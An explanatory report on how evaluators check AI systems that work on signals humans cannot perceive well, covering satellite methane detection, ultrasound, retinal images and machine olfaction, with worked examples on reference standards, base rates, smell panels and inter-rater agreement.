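# Overseeing AI in sensory domains that human evaluators cannot perceive

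## What oversight means when the evaluator cannot sense the signal

To oversee an AI system, people must be able to find out when its output is wrong. They can check text or ordinary pictures by reading or looking. But some AI systems work on signals that humans sense poorly or not at all, such as odours, infrared light, ultrasound, and patterns in medical images that no doctor can see. Chemists, physicians and remote-sensing scientists have had to judge claims about such signals for decades. They rely on substitutes for direct perception, such as trained smelling panels, false-colour maps and blind tests. A system's evaluator is the person or institution that must decide whether its claims are right.

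The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is one such evaluator. Its Methane Alert and Response System searches satellite data for leaks of methane, a colourless gas. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes MARS-S2L, the model that handles images from the public Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites. The model uses six bands of light, including two in the short-wave infrared, where methane absorbs light, as well as wind data and an earlier cloud-free image of the same place. For every pixel, it estimates the probability that the pixel belongs to a methane plume. From June 2024, UNEP used the model's detections to notify the Algerian authorities of a leak at a gas disposal facility in the Hassi Messaoud field. The leak had run since at least 1999 and released about 27,500 tonnes a year. According to UNEP's *MARS Algeria*, staff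 raised the site with government and company representatives at a training in September, and 14 October was the first time UNEP detected no emissions there.

How would anyone have known if the model had been wrong? UNEP has several checks, and they differ a good deal in strength. Analysts review every flagged detection before a notice goes out, as UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports, but the analysts cannot see the gas either. They look at other pictures computed from satellite data. Sometimes an operator finds the fault. In Kazakhstan an inspection traced a plume to a malfunctioning valve, the company replaced it in April 2025, and several satellites then showed no further emissions. That is much better evidence, because somebody stood next to the valve. It is also scarce: Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe six successful repairs or shutdowns from the first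 20 months of operation, against 2,776 notified detections over 26 months. And it works in one direction only. Nobody sends an inspector to a site where model and analysts both saw nothing, so site visits can expose false alarms but will rarely expose a miss. (Engineers have also released metered amounts of gas under passing satellites, which supplies a known answer for a handful of images.)

### Three situations

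Evaluators of smells, unlike evaluators of satellite images, can sense the signal they are judging, but they disagree about it. Smelling begins when molecules in inhaled air bind to receptor proteins on nerve cells in the nose. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023) puts the number of working receptor types at about 400. Each nerve cell carries one type, but one molecule can bind to several types and one type can respond to several molecules, so the brain has to interpret a combination of active receptors. On average, about 30% of the receptor gene variants differ in function between two people, according to *From musk to body odor*, and some people cannot smell a particular compound at all. People with an impaired version of one receptor, OR7D4, are less sensitive to the musky steroid androstenone and find it less unpleasant. Expectation also affects how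 people judge a smell. They accept a substance in a paper bag as good cheese when the label reads "parmigiano reggiano" but find it unbearable when the label reads "vomit". Two evaluators can therefore give different honest reports of the same sample without either being mistaken.

People perceive hyperspectral images and ultrasound only through a rendering, which is a version of the signal that they can see or hear.

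An ordinary colour photograph records three broad, overlapping bands of light at each pixel. A hyperspectral image records dozens to hundreds of narrow adjoining bands, which give a detailed spectrum for every point, as *AI-Driven Hyperspectral Imaging in Clinical Medicine* explains. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, covers wavelengths from 381 to 2,493 nanometres in steps of about 7.5, or roughly 280 bands, with pixels 60 metres across. Humans can see only up to around 700 nanometres. No screen can show 280 bands at once, so people look at a simplified image. For methane, this usually comes from a matched filter, which compares each pixel's spectrum with the gas's known absorption pattern and returns a single number, the estimated excess of methane. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of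 CH4 point sources*, report that UNEP's analysts work primarily from the resulting map. Roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes can look much like methane on it. When the team flagged everything above a fixed level on one version of the map, they caught 225 of 311 known leaks across 200 full scenes and raised 79,273 false alarms.

Medical ultrasound scanners work at millions of hertz, far above the human hearing range of about 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. A transducer on the skin sends a short pulse into the body, and part of the pulse returns wherever the acoustic impedance *Z* (density times the speed of sound) changes. *A Decade of Progress in Ultrasound Assessments* gives the reflected share of the intensity, for a boundary met head-on, as ((*Z*₂ − *Z*₁)/(*Z*₂ + *Z*₁))². The machine draws stronger echoes as brighter pixels and calculates their depth from the delay. If an echo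 returns after 65 microseconds and sound travels at 1,540 metres per second, the pulse has travelled ten centimetres in total, so the machine places the pixel at a depth of five centimetres. Most scanners assume that one speed for all tissue. *Understanding different aspects of blood supply of uterine fibroids* puts the resulting errors in size and shape at typically 2–5%. A clinician who measures an organ on the screen is measuring a map computed from echoes and this assumed speed.

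Photographs of the retina pose a different problem. They are ordinary colour pictures with nothing hidden from the human eye, yet neural networks can tell a patient's sex from them and eye specialists cannot do so reliably. Evaluators can quickly check the answer against the patient's record, but they cannot identify the cue. They therefore cannot tell whether the network uses a feature of the anatomy or a shortcut, such as a difference between two clinics' cameras that happens to correlate with the sex of their patients.

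### Claims about a percept and claims about the world

Oversight depends as much on what an AI system claims as on what its evaluator can sense. Human reports determine whether a claim about perception, such as "People will find this floral", is true, but they don't determine whether there is methane in the air. Donoghue makes a similar distinction within machine olfaction in *Hypersensory Intelligence*, a programme outline for the British research agency ARIA. The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, a contest for research teams, set out to predict how molecules smell to people, whereas Donoghue's proposed programme would sense things such as food spoilage and signs of disease, regardless of how they smell to people.

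People are the right instrument for testing a percept claim. If a fair sample of them smells the new molecule and reports floor cleaner, the claim that people will find it floral is false, whatever a chemical analysis shows. Maughan, in *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell*, observes that most AI systems in the fragrance industry learn from word tags that perfumers attached to known compounds, and that people will still smell the end result. That human check will remain the correct test for this kind of claim even if better sensors arrive.

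But the claim is incomplete unless it specifies which people are smelling and under what conditions. Receptors differ between individuals, and the paper-bag example shows how much a label can change what people report. Maughan cites a 2008 study in which people found odours more pleasant under positive names than under neutral or negative ones. Evaluations therefore need blinding, which means keeping the true answer, or the source of an answer, from the people who give or judge answers. For example, a perfumer who knows that a scent came from the company's own model is poorly placed to rate it.

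Reports are evidence about a world claim only to the extent that what people perceive tracks the thing itself. Donoghue recounts how Joy Milne, who has an inherited, unusually keen sense of smell, noticed a change in her husband's scent years before doctors diagnosed his Parkinson's disease. Ten neighbours who smelled nothing would not have refuted her. Researchers confirmed the finding by using mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to analyse compounds in skin oil. An experimental swab test based on these compounds is now 95% accurate.

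Some sentences can be read as claims about human perception or about physical facts. "This milk has gone off" may mean that people will find the smell sour, or that bacteria have multiplied past a safe level. A panel of people can settle the first claim by smelling the milk, and a laboratory culture can settle the second. An evaluator who doesn't ask which claim the system is making may well run the wrong test.

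In practice, world claims tend to be replaced by percept claims, usually because nothing better is available. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) counts a plume detector as operationally effective if it performs comparably to domain experts, who visually inspect the methane map. The claim "there is methane here" has become "an expert looking at this map would mark methane here". This substitution is defensible where experts are good, and the paper cites earlier campaigns in which they consistently identified most plumes above EMIT's detection limit. But it also means that a system is marked down for finding real gas that the experts did not mark. In *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026), for example, a meaningful fraction of the model's apparent false alarms matched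 real methane that cautious reference labels had left out. Adding more experts helps only up to a point. *Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for another satellite instrument, TROPOMI, in which two experts independently check each detection before publication. This guards against one person's mistake, but much less well against an artefact that would look like a plume to anyone.

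### Scoring a system against a reference standard

To score a system at all, an evaluator needs a reference standard: the measurement or judgement taken as correct. Machine-learning researchers usually call it ground truth. For yes-or-no claims the comparison fits in a table of two rows and two columns. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested MARS-S2L on 15,655 images of 697 sites that had played no part in its training, and analysts had marked plumes in 227 of them. The rates they published give these counts:

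| | Analysts marked a plume | Analysts marked no plume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 176 | 1,177 | 1,353 |
| Model raised no alarm | 51 | 14,251 | 14,302 |
| Total | 227 | 15,428 | 15,655 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, here 176 of 227, or 78%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, here 14,251 of 15,428, or 92%. Even at these rates, only 176 of the 1,353 alarms were true, or 13%, so an analyst checking these alarms will find nothing about seven times in eight.

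The cause is rarity. Only 1.4% of the images held a plume, and a small error rate on a very large number of empty images swamps a high detection rate on a few full ones. If *p* is the share of images with a plume, then

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

At sites the model had seen in training, sensitivity and specificity were nearly the same as at new sites (79% and 93%), but plumes were more common (5.7% of images), so a larger share of the alarms were true (41%). The share of true alarms in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another where the target is rarer. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model was right on 92% of the images from new sites, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been right on 98.5%.

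The system's operators can reduce false alarms by raising the probability needed for an alarm, but the system then misses more plumes. Across the whole test set, raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.98 increased the share of alarms that were real from 31% to 69% and lowered sensitivity from 79% to 58%. UNEP leans towards catching more plumes, since its analysts can discard false alarms but can't recover a plume they were never shown.

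Ratings such as "how floral, from 0 to 5" need a different measure. The common one is the Pearson correlation, which compares two lists of numbers, say a model's predictions *x* and people's average ratings *y*:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the two lists. The result is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie on a falling line. It does not depend on scale or offset, so a model that rates every odour exactly two points too high still scores 1. Dikeçligil and Gottfried report that predictions of 19 descriptive words in the DREAM challenge reached correlations of 0.21 for individual people and 0.41 for the group. At least some of the shortfall from 1 may come from the raters, because noise in their ratings limits the score any model can reach.

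Errors in the reference affect all of these measures. The table's columns record what analysts marked, which may not match where the gas was. It is especially hard to confirm that a scene contains no emissions. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) notes that no globally verified set of "zero-emission" images exists. Its model made 1,513 detections in 20,000 scenes chosen as free of emissions. On a closer look, 355 were probably real plumes, and the other 1,158 remained unconfirmed. For one of their tests, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues simply assumed that 10,434 scenes from around the world contained no methane plumes and counted every alarm in them as false, which gave a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

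Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that people create the ground truth for a task by deciding what to observe, which categories to use and who does the labelling, and that different decisions would have produced a different ground truth. One of their examples is a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types and 92% after its makers merged the types into five. Which figure is the right one depends on what the map is for. In another example, the compilers of a widely used mushroom dataset labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", so later users could not tell which species those were.

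The argument is persuasive about labels, but it does not extend to the things labelled. Whether a mushroom of unknown edibility is safe to eat does not depend on what the dataset's makers decided, and the same is true of whether there is methane over a gas field. The purpose of the labels does determine which errors an evaluator can tolerate. If analysts mark a plume only when they are sure, their labels are a good reference for deciding whether to write to a government, but a poor one for estimating how many leaks a model finds that people miss.

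## Trained human panels as the standard for smell

One untrained person is a poor judge of how something smells, because their answer depends on their receptors, the words they know for smells and what they sniffed a minute earlier. Laboratories instead measure smell with a panel of people. They select the panelists, train them on known samples, restrict the answers they can give, repeat each measurement and average the results. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, call trained panels the gold standard for describing smells, since no instrument reliably measures what people perceive.

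Panels do two jobs. Environmental laboratories use panels to measure how strong a smell is, by finding how much they must dilute a sample before people stop noticing it. Perfumers, food companies and neuroscientists use them to describe what something smells like. Both people and machines can be good at one task and mediocre at the other.

### Measuring how strong a smell is

EN 13725 is the European standard for measuring the odour concentration of a gas, such as air from a sewage works or a pig farm. Authorities use it to set permits and handle complaints from neighbours. The numbers that follow come from its 2003 edition, which the European standards body revised in 2022.

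The measurement uses an olfactometer, a machine that mixes the sample with odourless air in known proportions and delivers the mixture to a sniffing port. The operator starts with a mixture too weak for anyone to smell and raises the concentration step by step. At each step, panel members report whether they smell anything, or which of several ports carries the odour. Some presentations contain only clean air, to detect guessing.

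A member's threshold lies between the last dilution they missed and the first they detected. The laboratory takes the geometric mean of the two. Someone who smells nothing at a 1,400-fold dilution but notices the odour at 700-fold has a threshold of √(1,400 × 700), or about 990. The panel's result is the geometric mean of its *n* members' thresholds:

*Z* = (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The panel threshold is the geometric mean of its members' thresholds. Four members with thresholds of 500, 800, 1,000 and 2,500 give a panel threshold of 1,000, and the laboratory reports an odour concentration of 1,000 European odour units per cubic metre. An ordinary average would give 1,200. The geometric mean is better here because people's sensitivities differ by multiples, and one very sensitive member would otherwise dominate the result. If a member's threshold is more than five times the panel's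 or less than a fifth of it, the laboratory discards that member's results and recalculates.

One odour unit is defined as 123 micrograms of a reference chemical, the alcohol n-butanol, evaporated in a cubic metre of neutral gas, which is about 40 parts per billion. To join a panel, candidates must give at least ten threshold estimates for n-butanol, spread over at least three days. Their average must fall between 20 and 80 parts per billion, and their estimates must not vary too widely. The standard excludes people with an unusually sharp sense of smell as well as those with a dull one, because its purpose is repeatable results. Even so, a laboratory can meet the standard if its repeat measurements of the same sample differ by up to a factor of three.

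Different molecules act on different receptors, so a panellist who passes the screening with a normal threshold for n-butanol may still have an abnormal threshold for a factory's emissions. A minimum panel has only four members, so one who cannot smell the compound being tested can shift the result considerably. Odour concentration also does not distinguish the smell of bread from that of rotting fish.

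Panels cannot monitor the air at a factory fence all year, so some operators install electronic monitors, which combine several gas sensors with a statistical model. Technicians calibrate these monitors using a panel's measurements as the reference standard. They collect samples of the site's air at various strengths, have the panel measure part of each sample and expose the sensors to the rest. They then fit a function that converts the sensor signals into the panel's odour concentration, and check it on samples they kept out of the fit.

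The sensors also respond to gases that people cannot smell, so the fitted function holds only for air resembling the calibration samples. If the factory changes its process, the monitor may keep producing plausible numbers that no longer match what people smell, and only another round with a panel will expose the error. The panel's random errors partly cancel over many samples, but the monitor reproduces systematic ones, such as a whole panel's insensitivity to one compound.

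### Building a panel that can describe smells

Describing smells is harder to standardise than detecting them, because people must agree on words. The most thoroughly documented recent example is the panel that tested the Principal Odor Map, an AI model from Google Research that predicts how a molecule smells from its structure. The Monell Chemical Senses Center, a nonprofit institute in Philadelphia, ran the panel. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 article, describes the procedure.

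The researchers recruited 26 people aged 18 to 55 with a normal sense of smell and gave them kits of small vials. The volunteers worked through five sessions at home while an experimenter guided them by video call. In the first session, they learned a scoring method called rate-all-that-apply. The rater goes through a fixed list of words, chooses every one that fits the sample and scores each choice from 1 (slightly applicable) to 5 (very applicable). The list had 55 words, some broad, such as "fruity", and some narrow, such as "lemon".

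The volunteers then spent two sessions learning what the words meant. For each word, the researchers gave an explanation, showed a picture and had the volunteers smell a reference. The reference for "waxy" was a crayon, for "metallic" pennies rubbed against the skin, for "medicinal" Vicks VapoRub, and for "animal" a commercial standard imitating horse sweat. Without this step, two people could perceive the same smell and still describe it differently. Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023) mentions that panellists in past studies had confused "musty", like a wet basement, with "musky", like a perfume. Each session ended with a quiz on unlabelled references, after which the researchers revealed the answers and let people smell the vials again.

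In the last two sessions, the volunteers rated the same 20 common odorants twice. The researchers admitted those whose test-retest correlation exceeded 0.35 and who chose reasonable words, such as "mint" for a compound found in spearmint. Eighteen of the 26 volunteers passed.

A correlation of 0.35 is a low bar, because it means that a person's ratings on one day account for only about 12% (0.35²) of the variation in their ratings on another. The bar removes people who answer almost at random, and the panel relies on averaging to reduce the remaining error. If the members' errors are independent, averaging over *n* people divides the error by √*n*, so 15 people reduce it to about a quarter of one person's error. Averaging does not reduce errors that the members share.

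The panellists rated the molecules in batches of 50. Each panellist rated every molecule twice, smelling 25 vials per session. Between vials they took at least 30 seconds to clear their noses by breathing warm, moist air from a heated washcloth. The work took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers also used the warm-up at the start of each session to check that nobody had lost their sense of smell. At least 15 of the 18 members took part in every batch. Fifteen people rating 400 molecules twice on 55 words gives 660,000 ratings.

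The panel's average ratings were much more consistent than those of its individual members, with a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second rounds. That was higher than the correlation for the average ratings of the 49 people in the first DREAM smell challenge, who rated smells on 19 words. A few days of training seems to improve consistency more than tripling the number of raters, although the two studies used different molecules and vocabularies. Ratings were least consistent for faint smells, and the researchers later dropped 42 molecules that the panel had rated below 3 out of 10 for intensity.

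### The Principal Odor Map test

The model treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links. It starts with each atom's basic properties, such as its element, charge and number of attached hydrogens. Over several rounds, it updates each atom's numbers using those of the neighbouring atoms, so the numbers reflect larger and larger pieces of the molecule. It then adds up the atoms' numbers and converts the sum into 256 coordinates, the "map", which it uses to calculate a probability for each of 138 smell words. It was trained on about 5,000 molecules with labels from two fragrance-industry databases.

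Given two molecules held back from the same databases, one labeled with a particular odor word and one not, the model scored the labeled one higher for that word about 89% of the time. But held-back data share the labeling conventions and mistakes of their source. The panel was a harder test because the team collected new ratings of new molecules and did not change the model before scoring it.

The researchers chose those molecules from a catalogue of about a million that they could buy, after filtering for price, purity, safety and likely odour. They looked for molecules on which a model would do badly if it simply copied the smell of the most similar known molecule. Some were close in structure to a known molecule but had a different predicted smell, and others shared a predicted smell with known molecules of quite different structure. This makes the test demanding, but the researchers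 partly used the model's own predictions to choose the molecules, so the score may not hold for molecules in general.

The researchers also had to correct a bias in the scoring. The model gives a number for every word, whereas a panellist typically chose about three. When the researchers shuffled the model's predictions among the molecules, the mismatched predictions still scored above zero. A model can do this by giving "sweet" a high score for every molecule, since "sweet" was the panel's most common word. To remove the bias, the researchers calculated each rater's average score for each word across all molecules and subtracted it from that rater's scores. They did the same for the model.

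They then checked, for each molecule, whether the model's profile or the median panellist's was closer to the panel's average. The panellists had smelled the samples. The model, working only from structural formulas, was closer for 53% of the molecules. The previous best method, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) working from a list of the fragments in each molecule, was closer than the median panellist for 41%.

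Does a panellist's own rating form part of the average used to score that panellist? Neither version of the paper describes leaving it out, and a figure compares individual panellists with one and the same panel average, which suggests that the team kept it in. Each person then contributes about a fifteenth of their own standard and gets a slightly flattering score. The model has no such advantage, so in this respect the comparison is tilted against it. (How much a win over the median panellist proves also depends on how far the panellists agree with one another.)

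The article describes the model as roughly on par with the median panellist, which fits a result of 53%. In its press release, the Monell Center said the model had predicted the group's average better than "any single panelist in the study", a stronger claim that the published comparison does not support.

The model stayed within the range of the human raters for every word except "musk" and beat the median panellist on 30 of the 55 words. It did best on smells with a clear chemical cause, such as "garlic" (sulphur) and "fishy" (amines). It did worst on "musk", which has no such cause. At least five structurally distinct families of molecules smell musky, and a model trained on too few examples of one family has little basis for recognising another. The reference standard for musk was also weak, because the panellists agreed poorly about it. Lee and colleagues suggested in the preprint that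 inherited differences may be part of the reason.

The study also tested trios of odorants in which the two with similar structures do not smell alike. The preprint reported that the model had picked 41 such trios and that the panel confirmed its choices. In the final article, Lee and colleagues described 41 trios selected from the ratings without using the model, which is a fairer test. The model got half of them right, no better than guessing between two options, and the random forest got 19%. Because all the trios were chosen to mislead anyone who judges by structure, the result shows that the model is misled less often than the older random forest method, but not that it can reliably tell which pair smells alike.

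### What was in the vials

A panel smells the air above the vial, and the contents of that air may not match the supplier's label. A trace of a pungent impurity can mask a faint main ingredient. Because every panellist smells the same impurity, they will agree with one another, and averaging their ratings will not remove the error.

The team therefore sent 50 of the 400 samples to the University of Reading for a chemical check. A gas chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different compounds come out at different times. Half of the stream then goes to a detector and half to a port where an expert sniffs it and records when each smell appears and what it is like. A separate run with a mass spectrometer identifies the compounds. If the expert smells butter at a time when the intended molecule is not coming out, the smell comes from another compound in the sample.

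The two versions of the paper give somewhat different counts, and the later ones take precedence:

| | 2022 preprint | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Samples checked | 50 | 50 |
| Intended molecule alone caused the smell | 12 | 11 |
| Intended molecule and contaminants both contributed | 16 | 20 (in 5 of them, contaminants contributed in a major way) |
| Contaminants alone caused the smell | 18 | 15 |
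| Cause unclear | 4 | 4 |
| Molecules removed from the test for known or suspected contamination | 26 | 32 |
| Molecules left in the test | 320 | 323 |

The intended molecule was solely responsible for the smell in fewer than a quarter of the 50 samples. These samples were not typical, since the team had deliberately included cases where the model and the panel disagreed, and fishy and garlicky samples were over-represented. Lee and colleagues estimated that 31.5% of the whole set of 400, or about 126 molecules, had significant contamination. They removed 32 for that reason. If the estimate is right, dozens of contaminated samples must have stayed in the final test, even allowing for molecules dropped for other reasons.

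The panel described one sample as buttery, sweet and dairy-like, but the smell came from diacetyl, a well-known butter aroma left in the vial. The model had no information about this contaminant, so a correct prediction for the pure molecule would have counted as an error. In another case, a wrong prediction was counted as correct. The panel and the model both described a compound as piney and floral, but the pine smell came from a contaminant, borneol, and the pure molecule smelled only floral.

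In both cases the panel correctly described how the sample smelled. Fifteen trained people can settle whether a sample smells of butter, but a panel of any size needs a chromatograph to identify which molecule is responsible. Lee and colleagues judged that pure samples would have improved the model's results in 6 of the 50 cases, worsened them in another 6, and left them unchanged in 21. They could not tell in the remaining 17. So the contamination probably made the score less precise without biasing it strongly in either direction.

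The team excluded some molecules as suspect without a chemical check because they smelled strongly of fish, garlic or sulphur and nothing in their structure explained the smell. This is sensible chemistry, since a sulphur contaminant was the cause in both checked cases where a sulphur-free molecule smelled sulphurous. But the rule discards samples for smelling different from what their structure predicts, and a structure-based model would tend to get those samples wrong. The preprint reports that the exclusions had no significant effect on the model's performance.

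Outsiders can check only part of this because the team released the ratings and the model's predictions but withheld the training code and about 45% of the molecular structures. Google Research funded the work, and during review three authors joined Osmo, a company set up to commercialise it.

### From single molecules to mixtures

Almost everything people smell in daily life is a mixture, and panels can test only a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures. A set of 144 odorants yields more than 700 trillion different blends of ten. If the smell of a blend could be predicted from its parts, an evaluator could check many claims about blends by calculation and use the panel only for the doubtful ones.

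*A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second DREAM smell challenge. Teams had to predict how different two mixtures smell to people, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (as different as possible). The 26 teams had about three months and 507 measured pairs for training. Nineteen submitted predictions for 46 pairs whose measurements the organisers had withheld.

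Four teams tied for first place. The organisers then averaged the predictions of six strong entries, and this combined model reached a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. They also built a version without chemical features, which used only the smell words predicted for the individual ingredients and did slightly better, at 0.61. The first and second halves of the human trials correlated at 0.69, which the organisers treated as the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach against ratings this noisy.

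These figures are less reliable than they look. With 46 pairs, the usual approximation puts a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.74 around a correlation of 0.57, which includes both 0.61 and the ceiling. The organisers also chose the six entries after seeing their results on the same 46 pairs. The combined model's correlation was only 0.38 to 0.45 within each of the three kinds of pair in the test, so some of the overall 0.57 comes from distinguishing between the kinds.

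A later experiment by Satarifard and colleagues provides better evidence. People rated 50 newly designed pairs, and the words-only model scored 0.54, while people's own ratings in two separate sessions correlated at 0.74. The model has some predictive power but falls short of the ceiling set by people's agreement with themselves. The organisers also included two comparisons with obvious answers, and people correctly rated a strawberry-scented molecule as very close to itself and a garlic odour as far from pineapple. Such controls are easy to add, and they show whether raters are using the scale properly even when nobody knows the right answers for the other pairs.

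Why should words do better than chemistry? One explanation is that once a model knows how each ingredient smells, the blend holds few surprises. Mainland (2026), in *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure*, reports direct support for this. A trained panel described 432 mixtures made from 144 odorants, and for nearly all of them a plain average of the ingredients' profiles was enough:

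predicted profile of a mixture = (profile₁ + profile₂ + … + profileₖ) / *k*

If one ingredient scores 4 for "floral" and 0 for "fruity", and another scores 0 and 3, the formula predicts 2 for floral and 1.5 for fruity. These predictions were nearly as accurate as noise in the ratings allowed. They were equally accurate for mixtures that earlier researchers thought produced smells absent from the ingredients. Mainland also used the method to imitate food aromas. For 18 of 24 foods, the resulting blends came closer to the real aroma than published reconstructions based on chemical analysis.

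This result is surprisingly simple for a sense with so many receptor types, and it comes from a workshop abstract that does not describe the exceptions. It probably depends on how strong the ingredients are. Satarifard and colleagues note that strong components can mask weak ones and that most of their data came from mixtures with matched intensities. Smells in a kitchen or a rubbish tip are not matched in this way. The evidence also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Mainland was a senior author of the Principal Odor Map study, took part in the mixture challenge and sits on Osmo's scientific advisory board. The 2025 round of the contest may provide an outside check. According to DREAM Challenges, it asks teams to predict 51 smell words for more than 650 mixtures, each rated twice by at least 15 trained panellists.

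### Osmo's claim of human-level smell

In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported Osmo's claim that its current system had reached a human level of "olfactory intelligence". According to Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a French summary of that report, Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, says the system detects and distinguishes odours as well as an average person and creates them about as well as a junior perfumer. The company also says that in October it beat the in-house perfumers of one of the world's largest consumer-goods groups.

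The system draws on far more data than the 2023 model did. Le Fil IA reports more than 10 million human labels from about 70 trained raters, along with continuous chemical measurements. Osmo gives a lower figure of 5 million annotations on its website. Public databases held fewer than 200,000 human descriptions of smells, according to Wiltschko. The additional data make a large improvement on the 2023 model quite likely.

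Neither Osmo's website nor Le Fil IA's summary points to a published test showing that the system has reached human level. The public evidence consists of the 2023 panel test, which covered an earlier model and single molecules, and the DREAM mixture contest. In the contest, an open-source copy of the Principal Odor Map did worse than the combined model on the 46 hidden pairs. Neither evaluated the system Osmo described in November.

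The company's statements would need three separate tests, and suitable methods exist for all of them. To test detection, a laboratory could give the machine and a screened panel the same series of dilutions, with clean air mixed in. To test whether people can tell odours apart, sensory scientists have long used the triangle test, in which two of three samples are identical and the taster or sniffer must find the odd one out. The baseline is one in three, the success rate from guessing. A contest between perfumers and a machine needs blinded judges and an identical brief for both sides. An evaluator can conclude very little from Osmo's victory without knowing who judged the contest, how many scents it involved and whether the judges were blinded.

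The "average person" standard also depends on how much training that person has had. Untrained people describe smells much less consistently than people who have spent weeks with reference vials, and Osmo's raters are trained. A system could comfortably beat the public and still be worse than a trained panel. The comparison with people hardly matters for some of the uses Osmo has in mind. For example, the company has tested whether its technology can spot counterfeit trainers from the chemicals in their materials, and those results should be checked against whether the shoes are genuine.

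### Whose smell is the average?

A more basic objection to panels is that people inherit different smell receptors, so the average over fifteen panellists may describe something none of them perceives. Suppose eight panellists cannot smell a certain musk and rate it 0, while the other seven find it overwhelming and rate it 5. The average is 2.3, which could also be the average for a compound that everyone finds mildly musky. A model that predicts 2.3 for both would get a perfect score, even though nobody on the panel would agree with its rating of the first.

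Lee and colleagues reply that they designed their model to predict the population average, much as colour maps predict average colour vision, and that it does not yet account for individual differences. They add that group averages of odour ratings stay stable across repeated measurements, even though individuals vary. For many purposes, the evaluator needs only an average. A soap manufacturer selling to millions cannot tailor the scent to each customer's receptors, and a regulator has to set one limit for a whole district.

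The argument from stability is weaker than it sounds, though. The average of 2.3 in the example would be stable, because the same eight people would smell nothing on the second day either. High test-retest reliability rules out random error in the average, but it does not show that the panel's members perceive the same thing. The comparison with colour also overstates the case for smell panels. People with normal colour vision share three types of colour receptor and mostly accept the same colour matches, whereas there may be no "normal" sense of smell for an average to represent.

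A panel's average is also not quite the population's average. Lee and colleagues drew their panel from one city, and 18 people cannot represent every common receptor variant. If one person in ten cannot smell a compound, a randomly drawn panel of 15 will include no such person about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). EN 13725 deliberately excludes people with an unusual sense of smell. A resident with a sharp sense of smell may therefore smell, and be bothered by, air that a laboratory correctly measures at less than one odour unit.

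Much of the problem would disappear if evaluators looked at the spread of the ratings as well as their average. Lee and colleagues published the individual ratings, so others can find the words on which the panel splits into groups. Evaluators could then credit a model for predicting the split. The gap between individual and group scores in the first DREAM challenge comes partly from inconsistency in each person's ratings and partly from real differences in how people perceive smells. Separating the two requires each person to smell the same samples more than once.

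## Agreement between raters and the limit it sets on any score

Evaluators who rely on human raters need to know how closely those raters agree. Disagreement among the raters sets the noise ceiling and affects what it means for an AI system to match or beat a person.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose two analysts look at the same 100 satellite images and each marks the ones that show a methane plume. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images on which they give the same answer. But two people marking images at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

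κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each analyst had marked as many images as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the calculation for two sets of images, one where plumes are common and one where they are rare.

| | Plumes common | Plumes rare |
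|---|---|---|
| Both analysts marked a plume | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first analyst did | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second analyst did | 5 | 5 |
| Neither did | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the first set, each analyst marked half the images, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second, each marked only 7 of the 100, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, nearly all of it from images that both would leave unmarked. With the same ten disagreements, kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when observed agreement is high.

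Critics regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may both call most images empty because most images are empty, and kappa gives them no credit for it. But the low value is also a fair warning. In the second set, at least one analyst marked a plume on 12 images, and both marked one on only two of those. That should worry an evaluator who cares about plumes, and the 90% figure doesn't show it.

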